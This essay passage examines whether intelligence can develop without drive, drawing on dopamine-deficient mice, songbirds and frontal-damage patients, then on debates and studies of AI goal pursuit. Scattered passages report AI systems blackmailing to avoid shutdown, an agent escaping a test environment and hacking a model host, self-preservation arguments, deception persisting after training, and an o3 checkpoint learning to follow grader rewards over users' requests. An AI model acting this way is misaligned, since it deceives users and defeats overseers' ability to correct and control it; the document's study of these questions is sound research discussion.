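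In mice without dopamine, the dopamine cells and most features of the striatum looked normal, so the basic wiring for movement and feeding evidently develops without it. It is harder to test whether these mice can learn, because they barely move and so have little chance to learn anything or to show what they know.

Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005), in *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, got around this by giving the mice caffeine, which makes them move about and eat even without dopamine. In a T-shaped maze with food in one arm, the mice on caffeine chose an arm at random. They ate the food when they came across it, but took about three times as long to approach it as mice on levodopa.

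The researchers later gave the caffeine group levodopa as well, and on the first day these mice favoured the arm with the food. So they had learned where the food was while they had no dopamine, but had not used what they knew. Tolman's late-fed rats did much the same, though they had lacked food rather than dopamine.

This is the best evidence that an animal can learn about a reward without being driven to seek it. But the caffeine may have restored some drive. *Dopamine in the Brain*, a review, describes caffeine's mechanism in these mice as unknown. It may act on the striatal cells that begin the indirect route. Dopamine normally inhibits these cells, so caffeine could partly stand in for it, although caffeine is unlikely to reproduce the short bursts of dopamine that follow a better-than-expected outcome.

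Mice without dopamine may also keep some drive of their own. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, researchers gave these mice soft food because they have difficulty eating hard pellets. Three days after their last dose of levodopa, the mice still went to eat about as often as normal mice, though they ate less.

The mice also had dopamine activity while they were growing up, because they need regular levodopa to survive. Each dose lets them move and eat for a few hours, so by the time they entered the maze, they had spent part of nearly every day with something like normal drive.

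### A task they did not learn

The same laboratory found a limit to what these mice could learn. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning* (Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues, 2006), ten mice on levodopa first learned that pressing either of two levers produced food. The researchers then changed the rule so that only the lever under a blinking light worked. Over twelve daily sessions, five mice on levodopa came to prefer that lever, while five on caffeine did not.

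When the caffeine group switched to levodopa, they improved gradually, whereas the mice in the T-maze had favoured the correct arm at once. This gradual improvement suggests that the caffeine group were learning the rule for the first time. But they improved faster than the levodopa group had, so they may have learned something on caffeine.

It isn't clear why mice without dopamine could learn a place but not a lever, but part of the reason may be that they took too long to reach the food. Mice on levodopa pressed the lever and collected the food within about five seconds. Mice on caffeine pressed half as often and wandered around the chamber before they found the pellet, and a long gap between an action and its result makes the two harder to connect. If this is right, dopamine helped the mice learn mainly by getting them to the food quickly. KD, who rarely anticipated the green light before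 he took levodopa, may have had a similar problem.

The other explanation is that the caffeine mice lacked the dopamine bursts that mark which actions are worth repeating. In a further test, a virus restored dopamine mainly to the dorsal striatum by repairing the gene in the midbrain cells that connect to it. The treated mice learned the lever task normally, but they also worked as hard for food as normal mice did, so the result fits either explanation.

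Songbirds provide better evidence that dopamine does more for learning than keep an animal active. A young zebra finch learns its song without food rewards, by listening to an adult and practising until it can match the adult's song. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*, a review, reports that young finches copy the song poorly if they lose dopamine in Area X, the part of the basal ganglia that serves song.

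Adult birds with the same kind of damage still sing, although their pitch drops. In *Dopamine Depletion Affects Vocal Acoustics and Disrupts Sensorimotor Adaptation in Songbirds*, researchers made birds hear their own songs a semitone too high or too low. Healthy birds compensate by shifting their pitch in the opposite direction. The damaged birds' pitch fell in both cases, so they weren't correcting the error. They could still sing a song they had learned but could no longer adjust it, which is what we would expect if the objection about adult patients is right.

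### Frontal damage in infancy

Few people have brain damage early enough in life to show how intelligence develops after it. *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009) reports on seven people at the University of Iowa with damage to the front part of the frontal lobes.

| Patient | Age at damage | IQ | Social impairment |
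|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before birth | 84 | Severe |
| 2 | Birth | 96 | Severe |
| 3 | 7 days | 71 | Severe |
| 4 | 3 months | 98 | Severe |
| 5 | 16 months | 99 | Severe |
| 6 | 4 years 8 months | 106 | Severe |
| 7 | 5 years 2 months | 93 | None |

Five of the seven patients had an IQ in the average range, yet none of the three adults (patients 1, 4 and 5) could live independently. In a comparison group of seven people with childhood damage elsewhere in the brain, the five who were still at school needed special teaching, but none of the seven had severe social problems, and both adults had degrees, jobs and spouses.

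The Iowa researchers had earlier examined two young adults in more detail. They seem to be patients 4 and 5, judging by their injuries and ages. The woman had been run over by a vehicle as a toddler. Her teachers thought her intelligent, but she rarely finished her work. She stole, lied and ran away from home, and punishment made little difference. The man had lost part of his right frontal lobe to tumour surgery as a baby. By the age of nine he lacked motivation, though he finished high school. Without the structure of school, he spent his time watching television and listening to music, ran up large debts and could not keep a job. Neither patient made realistic plans for the future.

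In the card game with two losing decks, both kept choosing the losing decks and showed no skin response beforehand, like people with similar damage from adulthood. When asked about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, people injured as adults can usually give sensible answers about what someone ought to do, as EVR could. But these two reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, at a level typical of ten-year-olds.

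The researchers think that the two patients may never have acquired the social and moral knowledge that people injured as adults keep. If so, adult cases understate what this part of the brain contributes, because a person needs it to acquire this knowledge but not to keep it. This is probably the most direct human evidence for the objection, but it comes from only two people. They may instead have learned what other people consider right but not cared enough to reason that way.

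Their ordinary IQs suggest the opposite. They learned vocabulary, arithmetic and problem-solving about as well as the average person, although the prospect of punishment had little effect on them. But both had college-educated parents, so they might have scored higher without the damage.

The early cases also do not show that someone can acquire intelligence without drive, because these people had plenty of drive in some respects. Anderson and colleagues retell the case of J.P., whom Spafford Ackerly and Arthur Benton described in 1948. His right frontal lobe had little or no tissue left, and his left was damaged. By the age of two or three he was wandering more than a mile from home, and as a young man he stole cars for joyrides. He seems to have had plenty of initiative, but he had trouble keeping to any long-term aim.

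J.P. did fairly well in school subjects, but only with almost constant supervision to keep him working. His teachers may have kept him learning in the same way that an examiner keeps a patient working through a reasoning test.

### What drive does for a learner, and who else could do it

Drive may contribute to learning in at least three ways. It may direct the learner's attention, keep the learner practising, and mark which outcomes count as success. Someone else could take over parts of each.

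Experiments with babies suggest that choosing what to attend to affects learning. In 2014 the psychologists Katarina Begus, Teodora Gliga and Victoria Southgate showed 16-month-olds pairs of unfamiliar objects and waited for them to point at one. They then demonstrated what either that object or the other one did. Ten minutes later, the babies were more likely to copy the demonstration if it had involved the object they pointed at, even though they had watched both kinds of demonstration equally closely.

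Surprise can have a similar effect. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson found that 11-month-olds learned more about a toy after it had appeared to pass through a wall. When given the toy, they tended to bang it, as though checking whether it was solid.

A teacher can choose the material instead, and can change it when the learner is bored or lost. A fixed set of data, such as recorded lessons, can also determine what the learner sees, but it cannot adapt to what a particular learner already knows, so it would probably need far more material to teach the same amount. The baby experiments suggest that something may be lost in either case, since the babies learned less from equally good demonstrations they hadn't asked for.

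Of the things drive does for learning, sustaining practice is the easiest for someone else to take over. J.P.'s supervisors did this, as do parents who make a child finish homework. When learning means taking in examples, a fixed set of recorded examples can provide endless repetition. It works less well for skills that depend on the learner's own attempts, because a recording cannot show what would have happened if the learner had acted differently. For example, a rat that watched a film of another rat in Tolman's maze might not find out where the other turns led.

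Practice is not enough without some way to learn from it. In the lever experiment on motor skills, rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum still hadn't mastered the task after 30,000 attempts. Dopamine may also help animals learn from practice. *Dopamine in Motor Cortex Is Necessary for Skill Learning and Synaptic Plasticity* reports that rats that had lost the dopamine connections in part of their motor cortex were worse at learning to reach for food.

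A learner can find out which answers are right from a teacher, or from a fixed stream of data that contains the answers. For example, someone who guesses the next word of a sentence can check by reading on, which is roughly how developers begin training a language model. The learner also needs some internal process that changes in response to the answer. The caffeine mice got food when they pressed the right lever, and the finches could hear their own songs, but neither learned normally from the result.

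Whether that process counts as drive depends partly on how drive is defined. If drive includes anything that adjusts a learner towards success, almost nothing could learn without it, so it is true more or less by definition that intelligence can't be acquired without drive. But if drive is only what starts and sustains unprompted action, a process can correct errors without it. A learner could then, in principle, become intelligent while others chose the lessons and kept providing them. The mice in the T-maze are a small example of learning without much seeking, but learning which of two arms contains food is much simpler than learning to reason.

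## The argument from apathetic patients to AI without drive

Rafal Smigrodzki (2005) used patients like KD to predict what advanced AI would be like. He posted his prediction, *The athymhormic AI*, to Extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in future technology. A week earlier he had told the list that a "pure epistemic engine (like a cortex without much else)" was unlikely to turn against its owners. He meant a machine that works out what is true but has no motives. He then found the athymhormia review, whose abstract describes motivation as a separate function between emotion and action. The patients seemed to match the machine he had imagined. He expected the first useful general AI to be "athymhormic, at least mildly so". If he was right, giving AI good goals would matter less, because the AI would hardly act on any goals.

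Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005), a researcher who worked on how to give AI safe goals, disagreed in a reply with the same title. He argued that an efficient thinker needs goals to decide what to think about and how much computing power to use on it. A design that could lack motivation would therefore fall behind competing designs. If it succeeded anyway, the lack of motivation would "wash out of its architecture".

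Yudkowsky had held nearly the opposite view six years earlier. In *Posthuman mind control*, Bostrom (1999) quotes him as writing that superintelligences probably have no goal systems, because goals are an inessential feature of human minds. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour means purposeful behaviour, so anything that behaves intelligently must have goals.

### The argument step by step

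Smigrodzki did not set out his argument formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some patients reason normally with almost no drive.
2. So intelligence does not need drive.
3. What is true of brains can be true of machines.
4. So a machine will lack drive unless somebody adds it.

Yudkowsky's main objection is to step 2. His point about deciding what to think about has a standard form in decision theory, where the value of an answer is how much better someone expects to do with it than without it. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain, and a person loses 2 points of comfort by carrying an umbrella and 10 by getting wet. Without a forecast, the person does best to carry the umbrella and lose 2 points, because leaving it at home loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average. With a perfect forecast, the person carries it only when rain is coming and loses 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on average. The forecast is therefore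 worth 1.4 points to this person, but it is worth nothing to someone who doesn't mind getting wet. The weather is the same for both people, so facts about the weather alone can't determine whether the question is worth asking.

This is a good reason to think that intelligence would be badly directed if nobody involved had goals, but the goals need not belong to the thinker. An examiner chooses the questions for a patient, and a user can choose them for a machine. The thinker still has to decide which line of reasoning to pursue, but wanting to answer the question at hand correctly may be enough to guide that choice.

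Yudkowsky suggested a similar explanation, that people have several goal systems and brain damage can disable the one for eating while sparing the one for thinking. On that view, the patients still have the drive that reasoning needs, and step 2 doesn't follow from their cases.

He also suspected that people mostly decide how to think by habit. He wondered whether, if he developed athymhormia, he would lose the techniques he was still deliberately practising but keep those he had learned more than a year before. This would be worth testing in patients, though an ordinary IQ test would probably miss such a loss. The loss would add to the doubts about evidence from adults who learned to reason while they still had normal drive.

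Bostrom's 1999 message raises a different problem for comparing AI with these patients. He separates emotions from goals, and imagines a cold military commander who feels nothing but still works efficiently to defeat the enemy. According to the athymhormia review, the patients can no longer turn feeling into action. A machine might not need to, because it might pursue a goal without having feelings, as the commander does.

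Step 3 is a safe inference if it is only about what is possible. KD's case shows that a physical system can score normally on an IQ test with very little initiative, so presumably some machine could do the same. But a single case doesn't show how likely developers are to build such a machine.

Whether engineers can build an AI that reasons without drive depends on how they build it. A stroke can remove much of a person's drive and spare their reasoning because some of the brain's machinery for motivation evolved in separate tissue. Yudkowsky called the human design "a grab-bag of ad-hoc mechanisms", and thought that in a well-designed AI the same mechanism would direct both thought and action. Training may not separate drive from reasoning in a neural network either, since it adjusts connections throughout the network to improve the output. Engineers might then be unable to remove the network's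 drive without damaging its reasoning. But a trained network may have no drive in the first place, and the lack of a boundary doesn't show that it has any.

For step 4, Smigrodzki relied on the complexity of the circuits that produce human motivation. He seems to have thought that nothing so elaborate would arise in a machine by accident. This is reasonable for a machine that people program part by part. But the brain's circuits evolved without a designer, because they helped animals survive and reproduce. Training also produces elaborate mechanisms that no programmer designed, if they improve the results. So whether a trained machine will have drive depends largely on whether drive improves the results, and we can't learn that from brain damage.

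The differences between brains and machines also undermine the opposite argument, that AI will have drives because every intelligent animal does. Unlike a computer program, an animal has to find food and avoid predators. Yudkowsky himself asked whether it was much wiser to generalise to AI from brain-damaged humans than from normal ones.

### The case from evolution

Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, makes a stronger argument for AI without drive, based on how animals and AI systems come to exist rather than on patients. An animal that fails to look after itself leaves fewer descendants, so mental abilities evolved only in creatures that also had the drives to survive and breed. Developers instead train a model to get better at a set of tasks, and the model's own survival is not part of the target. A stored model also persists without having to act, unlike an animal.

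Drexler concludes that the default result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. Intelligence and drive were never separate in evolved creatures, but he thinks this is due to their evolutionary history and that intelligence does not require drive.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) makes a similar case using dogs. He is answering Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition between companies and between militaries already exposes AI to natural selection, which tends to favour selfishness. Boudry agrees that AI systems vary, pass on features to later versions, and succeed or fail in the market. But he replies that dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how much they reproduce, and most are friendly because breeders select against aggression. Developers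 choose which models to release, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and customers want helpful models. He points out that competition between airlines has not made flying more dangerous, because passengers want to be safe.

Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* blames some of the confusion on the word "goal". An animal's goals are lasting drives that come with a sense of self and an urge to stay alive, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the situation. He thinks people who fear AI takeover start with the narrow sense of the word and then treat AI as if it had goals in the animal sense.

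Drexler and Boudry give good reasons to doubt that a survival instinct comes automatically with intelligence, but it is harder to infer from this that AI can be intelligent without drive.

Part of the difficulty is that language models learn from text by people, who value their own survival and often seek power. Drexler notes that the models can reproduce those patterns. This complicates Boudry's contrast between AI and cattle. He observes that cattle still kick and bleat in distress after thousands of years of domestication because breeders have only partly overwritten their wild ancestry, whereas AI has been under domestication for its entire existence. But human text gives a language model something like a wild ancestry. Drexler expects learned patterns to be easier to change than an animal's basic drives, which is plausible, though he argues for it only briefly.

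Boudry also holds that a language model can show only the appearance of deception, because deceiving people once it is in use has no effect on its future copies. But a neutered cat, which will have no offspring, still hunts because past selection shaped its wants. It matters more what training rewarded before the model's release. If training rewarded successful deception, even unintentionally, the model could go on deceiving people with nothing to gain from it.

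A machine could also develop a survival drive without being selected for survival. Staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a machine that pursues a goal and reasons well has grounds to avoid being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." *The Selfish Machine?*, the academic paper by Boudry and Friederich behind Boudry's 2025 essay, explicitly leaves this argument aside. Drexler answers that the argument holds only for systems that act on final goals, and that people who use it often forget this condition. He is right about the condition, but the goal in Russell's example could easily come from the person who wants coffee. A user's goal might make self-protection useful for as long as the task lasts, which matters little for a one-minute errand and more for a project of several months.

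John Clark, replying to Drexler on a mailing list, objected that a system which does one thing and not another must have at least temporary goals. He cited cases of AI systems resorting to blackmail to avoid being switched off. Drexler can accept the point about temporary goals. In *The Resource Frame*, his January 2026 revision of the essay, he says that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways. He calls this "contingent agency" and thinks it can come from imitating people, from reinforcement learning (training by reward), or from designs that keep a goal in place. He thinks developers can reduce these risks because they come from particular choices about how to build a system. The distinction could therefore help developers prevent blackmail, even though it matters little to the person being blackmailed.

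Drexler adds that his opponents carry the heavier burden of proof, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs to show only that some designs stay under control. That is fair if the dispute is over whether safe designs are possible. But his claim about what emerges "by default" is about what is likely, and a single safe design would not establish it, just as KD doesn't show that most intelligent machines would be passive. People can also worry about AI without believing that every capable system will be dangerous, since one developer who builds a dangerous system may be enough to cause the harm they fear.

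### A patient and a chatbot waiting for a prompt

Boudry writes that if nobody asks AI systems anything, they will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". The professor who sat in silence until his neurologist asked him something behaved somewhat similarly.

But the professor was awake and his brain was active during those silences. A chatbot isn't running between messages, so it can't decide to speak then. In the toy model of how people start actions, the patient's total stays too low, but an idle chatbot isn't calculating a total at all. Its silence is therefore not a sign of weak wants, just as a patient's stillness under general anaesthetic is not a sign of apathy.

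The professor was silent because he had lost his drive, whereas a chatbot is silent between replies because the software around it runs the model when a message arrives and stops it when the reply is complete. Developers could change that software without retraining the model.

Apathetic patients and AI agents differ more once they have started a task. Many patients stop when the prompting stops, but Dots, the agents OpenAI launched in September 2026, can continue a job after one instruction. Fried (2026) reports in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that a user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone. The dot can then keep working in the background and contact the user when it needs attention or more detail. Its ability to continue without repeated prompting makes it more like a healthy employee than like KD.

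Judging whether an AI system has drive, then, requires looking at what it does while it is running. A reader of Boudry's essay made this objection, describing how an agent system using OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, continuing over a weekend without human intervention. Boudry could reply that the system was still pursuing a target somebody had given it. Even so, a system that waits for instructions may act forcefully once it has them.

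### Software that supplies the prompt

Developers can make a machine that does nothing between prompts more active by prompting it more often. OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, has a "heartbeat" that starts a new turn for the model every 30 minutes by default, so that the model can raise anything that needs attention. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature in the company's Hermes agent. A user might instruct the agent to check a piece of software every ten minutes and report meaningful changes. Once ten minutes have passed and the session is idle, the program sends the model this instruction as an ordinary user message.

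To an observer, the agent seems to act on its own, but the model is still answering a prompt sent by a timer. A developer can therefore give a passive model a basic substitute for initiative with a timer and a stored prompt.

A timer can start the model, but how much of the goal comes from the user depends on the instruction. A model told to check one piece of software has little choice about what to do, while one told to raise anything that needs attention must judge what matters. The more open-ended the instruction, the more the model's actions are influenced by any tendency it has to favour one kind of outcome.

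Companies now sell this kind of initiative to the public. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced a feature that does research without waiting for a question and delivers personalised updates: "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation." Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps with people's goals and suggests ideas". Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things without waiting for a request each time, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). On 2 December 2026 OpenAI made them available to subscribers paying $20 a month, whereas individual subscribers had previously needed a $100 plan.

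Smigrodzki inferred that a machine without motives was unlikely to turn against its owners. But even if a model has no initiative, the product that contains it can act without being prompted. Whether an AI "lacks drive" therefore depends on whether one means the trained model alone or the model together with its timer, its instructions and its access to someone's email. This distinction affects how much the evidence from apathetic patients can reassure us about AI.

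### How the 2005 predictions turned out

Smigrodzki's prediction was fairly accurate. ChatGPT became widely useful while still responding only when prompted, so an early general system did lack initiation. But he had pictured a machine without motives, and a system that responds only when prompted could still have goals while it produces a response.

Yudkowsky's prediction that such a design would lose out looks wrong so far, since systems that waited for prompts did not fall behind ones with goals of their own. But his prediction was about a race to AI far beyond human intelligence, and that race isn't over.

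His alternative prediction, that the lack of motivation would disappear from any design that prospered, was more accurate. Developers began with systems that waited and then added ways for them to start work unasked. They seem to have done this more for convenience than because of the mental disadvantage he had in mind. When OpenAI introduced Pulse, it said that relying on questions "always puts the burden on you for the next step". Where the initiative comes from a heartbeat, developers changed the software around the model rather than the model's architecture.

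Yudkowsky was also right that something has to decide where to use computing power, though it need not be the model that does the thinking. In November 2026, according to Forlini, OpenAI introduced a system that sends some of a dot's tasks to models that need less computing power than its most capable one. This reflects OpenAI's interest in keeping costs down, so some of the goals that guide the computation are the company's. Within a task, the model still has to choose which possibilities to explore and when to stop. It may have learned to do this in training without a separate part that calculates utilities, in which case he was wrong that the function requires such a part.

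The 2005 exchange leaves open what happens as tasks get longer. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares argues that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to plan a long project fully in advance, so a system that succeeds at one has to keep steering towards the result as things go wrong. Some commenters on his post think people could build systems that reach long-run goals without the core parts wanting those goals. Evidence from the patients can't settle that disagreement, because it depends on what training produces.

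## Whether training for capability produces goal pursuit

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program, a grader scores the results, and training makes whatever the model did in its high-scoring attempts more likely. A model seems most likely to pick up drive along with skill during this stage.

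### How long tasks reward persistence

The grader often sees only the final result. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 10% chance of an obstacle, such as a missing file. A model that stops at the first obstacle finishes 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A model that gets past four obstacles out of five finishes 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). On a task with only two steps, the same models would finish 81% and 96% of the time. So the longer the task, the more training favours persistence, even if nobody set out to reward it.

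Persistence is the part of drive that sustains an action, so a model could be very persistent and still never start anything without being asked.

Getting past an obstacle involves noticing that a plan has failed, remembering what the plan was for and finding another. These steps are also part of problem-solving, much as Duncan's theory treats holding on to a goal as part of fluid intelligence. A network that learns skill and persistence together may well use the same connections for both. In that case, nobody could train it to do long tasks without also making it persistent, and separate acquisition would be false for the ability to do such tasks.

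Soares's claim that long-horizon ability goes with "wanting" relies on a behavioural definition. In his sense, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever it feels. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples. A system that succeeds at long tasks therefore wants something almost by definition, as Soares admits. He also claims that the system need not want the outcome its developers trained it to produce. This second claim is more substantial, but he offers even less argument for it.

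Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its online supplements. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they ask whether an AI could cure a disease without persisting through setbacks and devising its own experiments. They allow that a simple drug might be enough for Alzheimer's, but think that curing ageing would take a much more persistent system. They also argue that a drive can be useful even when it is slightly off target. Early humans who wanted hot meals and sharper axes left more descendants, although they wanted these things for their own sake. The mismatch mattered little until people invented birth control. Training could similarly give a model a drive that only tends to accompany high scores.

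Another supplement, *Orthogonality*, defends free combination. A person who needs money might become very good at making tiny titanium cubes, and the same planning ability could serve a mind that wanted cubes for their own sake. This is a good reason to think that a capable mind could have strange goals, but it doesn't support separate acquisition, because both minds want something.

### Pursuit that ends with the task

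A chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, but it does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board. Critics of Soares's argument think that much more capable systems could be similar. If a model gives good advice on achieving one result, it will give equally good advice on the opposite when a user asks, so the user controls what it "wants" by changing the prompt. The critics also doubt that a system needs a lasting want to handle surprises, since a person or a simple program can ask the model what to do next each time something changes. Drexler similarly holds that AI systems apply their intelligence to whatever task someone gives them.

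If the critics are right, training gives a model a general ability to pursue goals that people supply. The model would then acquire persistence along with intelligence but no goals of its own, so it would have acquired intelligence separately from drive only in a limited sense.

The chess example offers limited reassurance because a chess program does not represent the board as a physical object. A system that manages a project for months needs information about the people who could interrupt it. Whether it treats them as obstacles depends on what it learned in training, so researchers would need to measure trained models to resolve the disagreement.

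### Measuring persistence apart from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A weak model can therefore score 1 if it does as well as it can.

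The models worked with simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could measure each block repeatedly to average out errors. Two blocks chosen at random come to 15 centimetres on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 centimetres but only reaches 16.5, it scores 0.75, because it gained 1.5 of the 2 centimetres it could have gained over a random choice. The researchers also tested measuring separately to find out how well each model could do it.

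The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but were still well short of what it could have built.

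Shallice and Burgess's patients had a similar problem. They could do each errand but used their time badly when they had several to do. A model's low score could likewise be a resource artefact, because a longer task might demand more of some ability. Everitt and colleagues tested for this and found that the models nearly always identified how to approach the larger task, and that the greater length of text did not explain why they did worse. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait.

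These results show that training can produce a skill without an equally strong tendency to use it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. This gives some support to the view that capability and persistence are acquired separately, though none of the models lacked persistence altogether. The study also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. Developers use reinforcement learning to train those models to work through problems at length, so the argument about long tasks applies most strongly to them.

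### Preferences that do little to motivate

Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard a model pursues a goal in its instructions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that the instructions had not supplied. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. For each model, they then worked out the numerical values for the outcomes that best fitted its choices.

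A model choosing at random would have circular preferences, like those of some patients with ventromedial damage, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them in fewer than 1%. These models also tended to follow their rankings when answering freely. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option they ranked highest over 60% of the time.

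The more capable models had more coherent preferences, although nobody had designed those preferences as a system. This counts somewhat against separate acquisition, since goal content seems to develop along with ability. The models' preferences also grew more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. This similarity is not evidence against free combination, because models trained on very different text might have diverged.

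But a model could rank outcomes consistently without wanting any of them, just as someone could rank sports cars without wanting to own one. Other researchers also question how stable the preferences are. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that leading models' cultural preferences are surprisingly erratic. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) accepts that Mazeika's rankings survive translation into seven languages, but argues that a model's preferences change with the setting in which people use it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that models' later actions matched the preferences inferred from their choices between uncertain outcomes much better than the preferences they stated.

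Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the rankings motivate the models. They first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, since the fitted values predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which ranked either high or low in that model's preferences. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome a win would fund.

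| Change to the prompt | Comparisons won by the changed version |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added plea to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

If the change had no effect, the changed version would win half the time. The models wrote better when someone urged them to, but did not write better to get an outcome they preferred. Similarly, Schmidt's patients squeezed as hard as the experimenters told them to, regardless of the money.

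One alternative explanation is that the models did not believe the sponsor was real. But they wrote worse when the prompt described harmful outcomes, so they did not simply ignore what it said about consequences. They may have been reacting to kinds of harm that developers had specifically trained them to avoid. Training may also teach a model to do a job equally well whoever benefits, as a conscientious translator would.

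Zhou and Ackerman's experiment makes Mazeika's results much weaker evidence that capable models have drives. It suggests that a model can acquire a coherent ranking of outcomes without a general tendency to work towards those it ranks highest. But each piece of writing was a single short task, and a preference that has no effect on an essay might matter more in a project with many decisions.

### Errors without a consistent direction

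A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested for this by splitting models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose two thermostats are set to 20 degrees. One always heats the room to 23, so its bias is 3 and its variance is 0. The other heats it to 17 half the time and 23 the other half, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 9. Both have a mean squared error of 9, but only the first behaves as though it were aiming at the wrong temperature. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first thermostat and 1 for the second.

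The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family of models the same problems at least 30 times each. The problems included science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more inconsistent their errors were. Harder problems take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were again more inconsistent, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

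Model size had mixed effects on how consistent errors were. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions they were at least as inconsistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a step-by-step method of finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The networks seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

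Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, training for capability does not reliably produce coherent goals, which fits the view that ability and goal pursuit are partly separate.

However, a system can make inconsistent errors and still pursue a goal persistently. A climber who always heads for the summit may fail once because of bad weather and again because of a broken rope. These failures are unrelated, but the climber's drive is the same on both attempts. The study shows that models' mistakes often don't reflect pursuit of a consistent wrong goal, but their successes may still come from pursuing the right one. Developers can also reduce the inconsistency. Combining several attempts at the same question lowered the variance, and the researchers expect other ways of correcting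 errors to do the same.

They also chose tasks with little difference between what training rewarded and what the developers intended. They worry that where the two differ, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

### Learning to pursue what the grader rewards

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied such a difference during a real training run. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at several points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

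They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that graders reward a certain programming style, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. For the other copy, the documents swapped the two preferences. The measure was

grader gap = (use of the style when the grader prefers it) − (use of the style when the other authority prefers it)

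For instance, if the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Comparing copies with opposite beliefs rules out the possibility that the documents merely made one style more familiar.

The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed close to zero, so the model was not just becoming more obedient in general. In two tests where honesty meant failing a task, the late version's behaviour depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. When a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader would reward even ones, it answered 4.

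This is the most direct evidence that training for capability can change goal content. The developers were trying to make the model more capable, and it came to act more on what it believed would score well. But this was one training run, and a different way of grading might not have had the same effect. The method also can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the related problem that a system with the wrong goals may behave helpfully because doing so happens to serve those goals.

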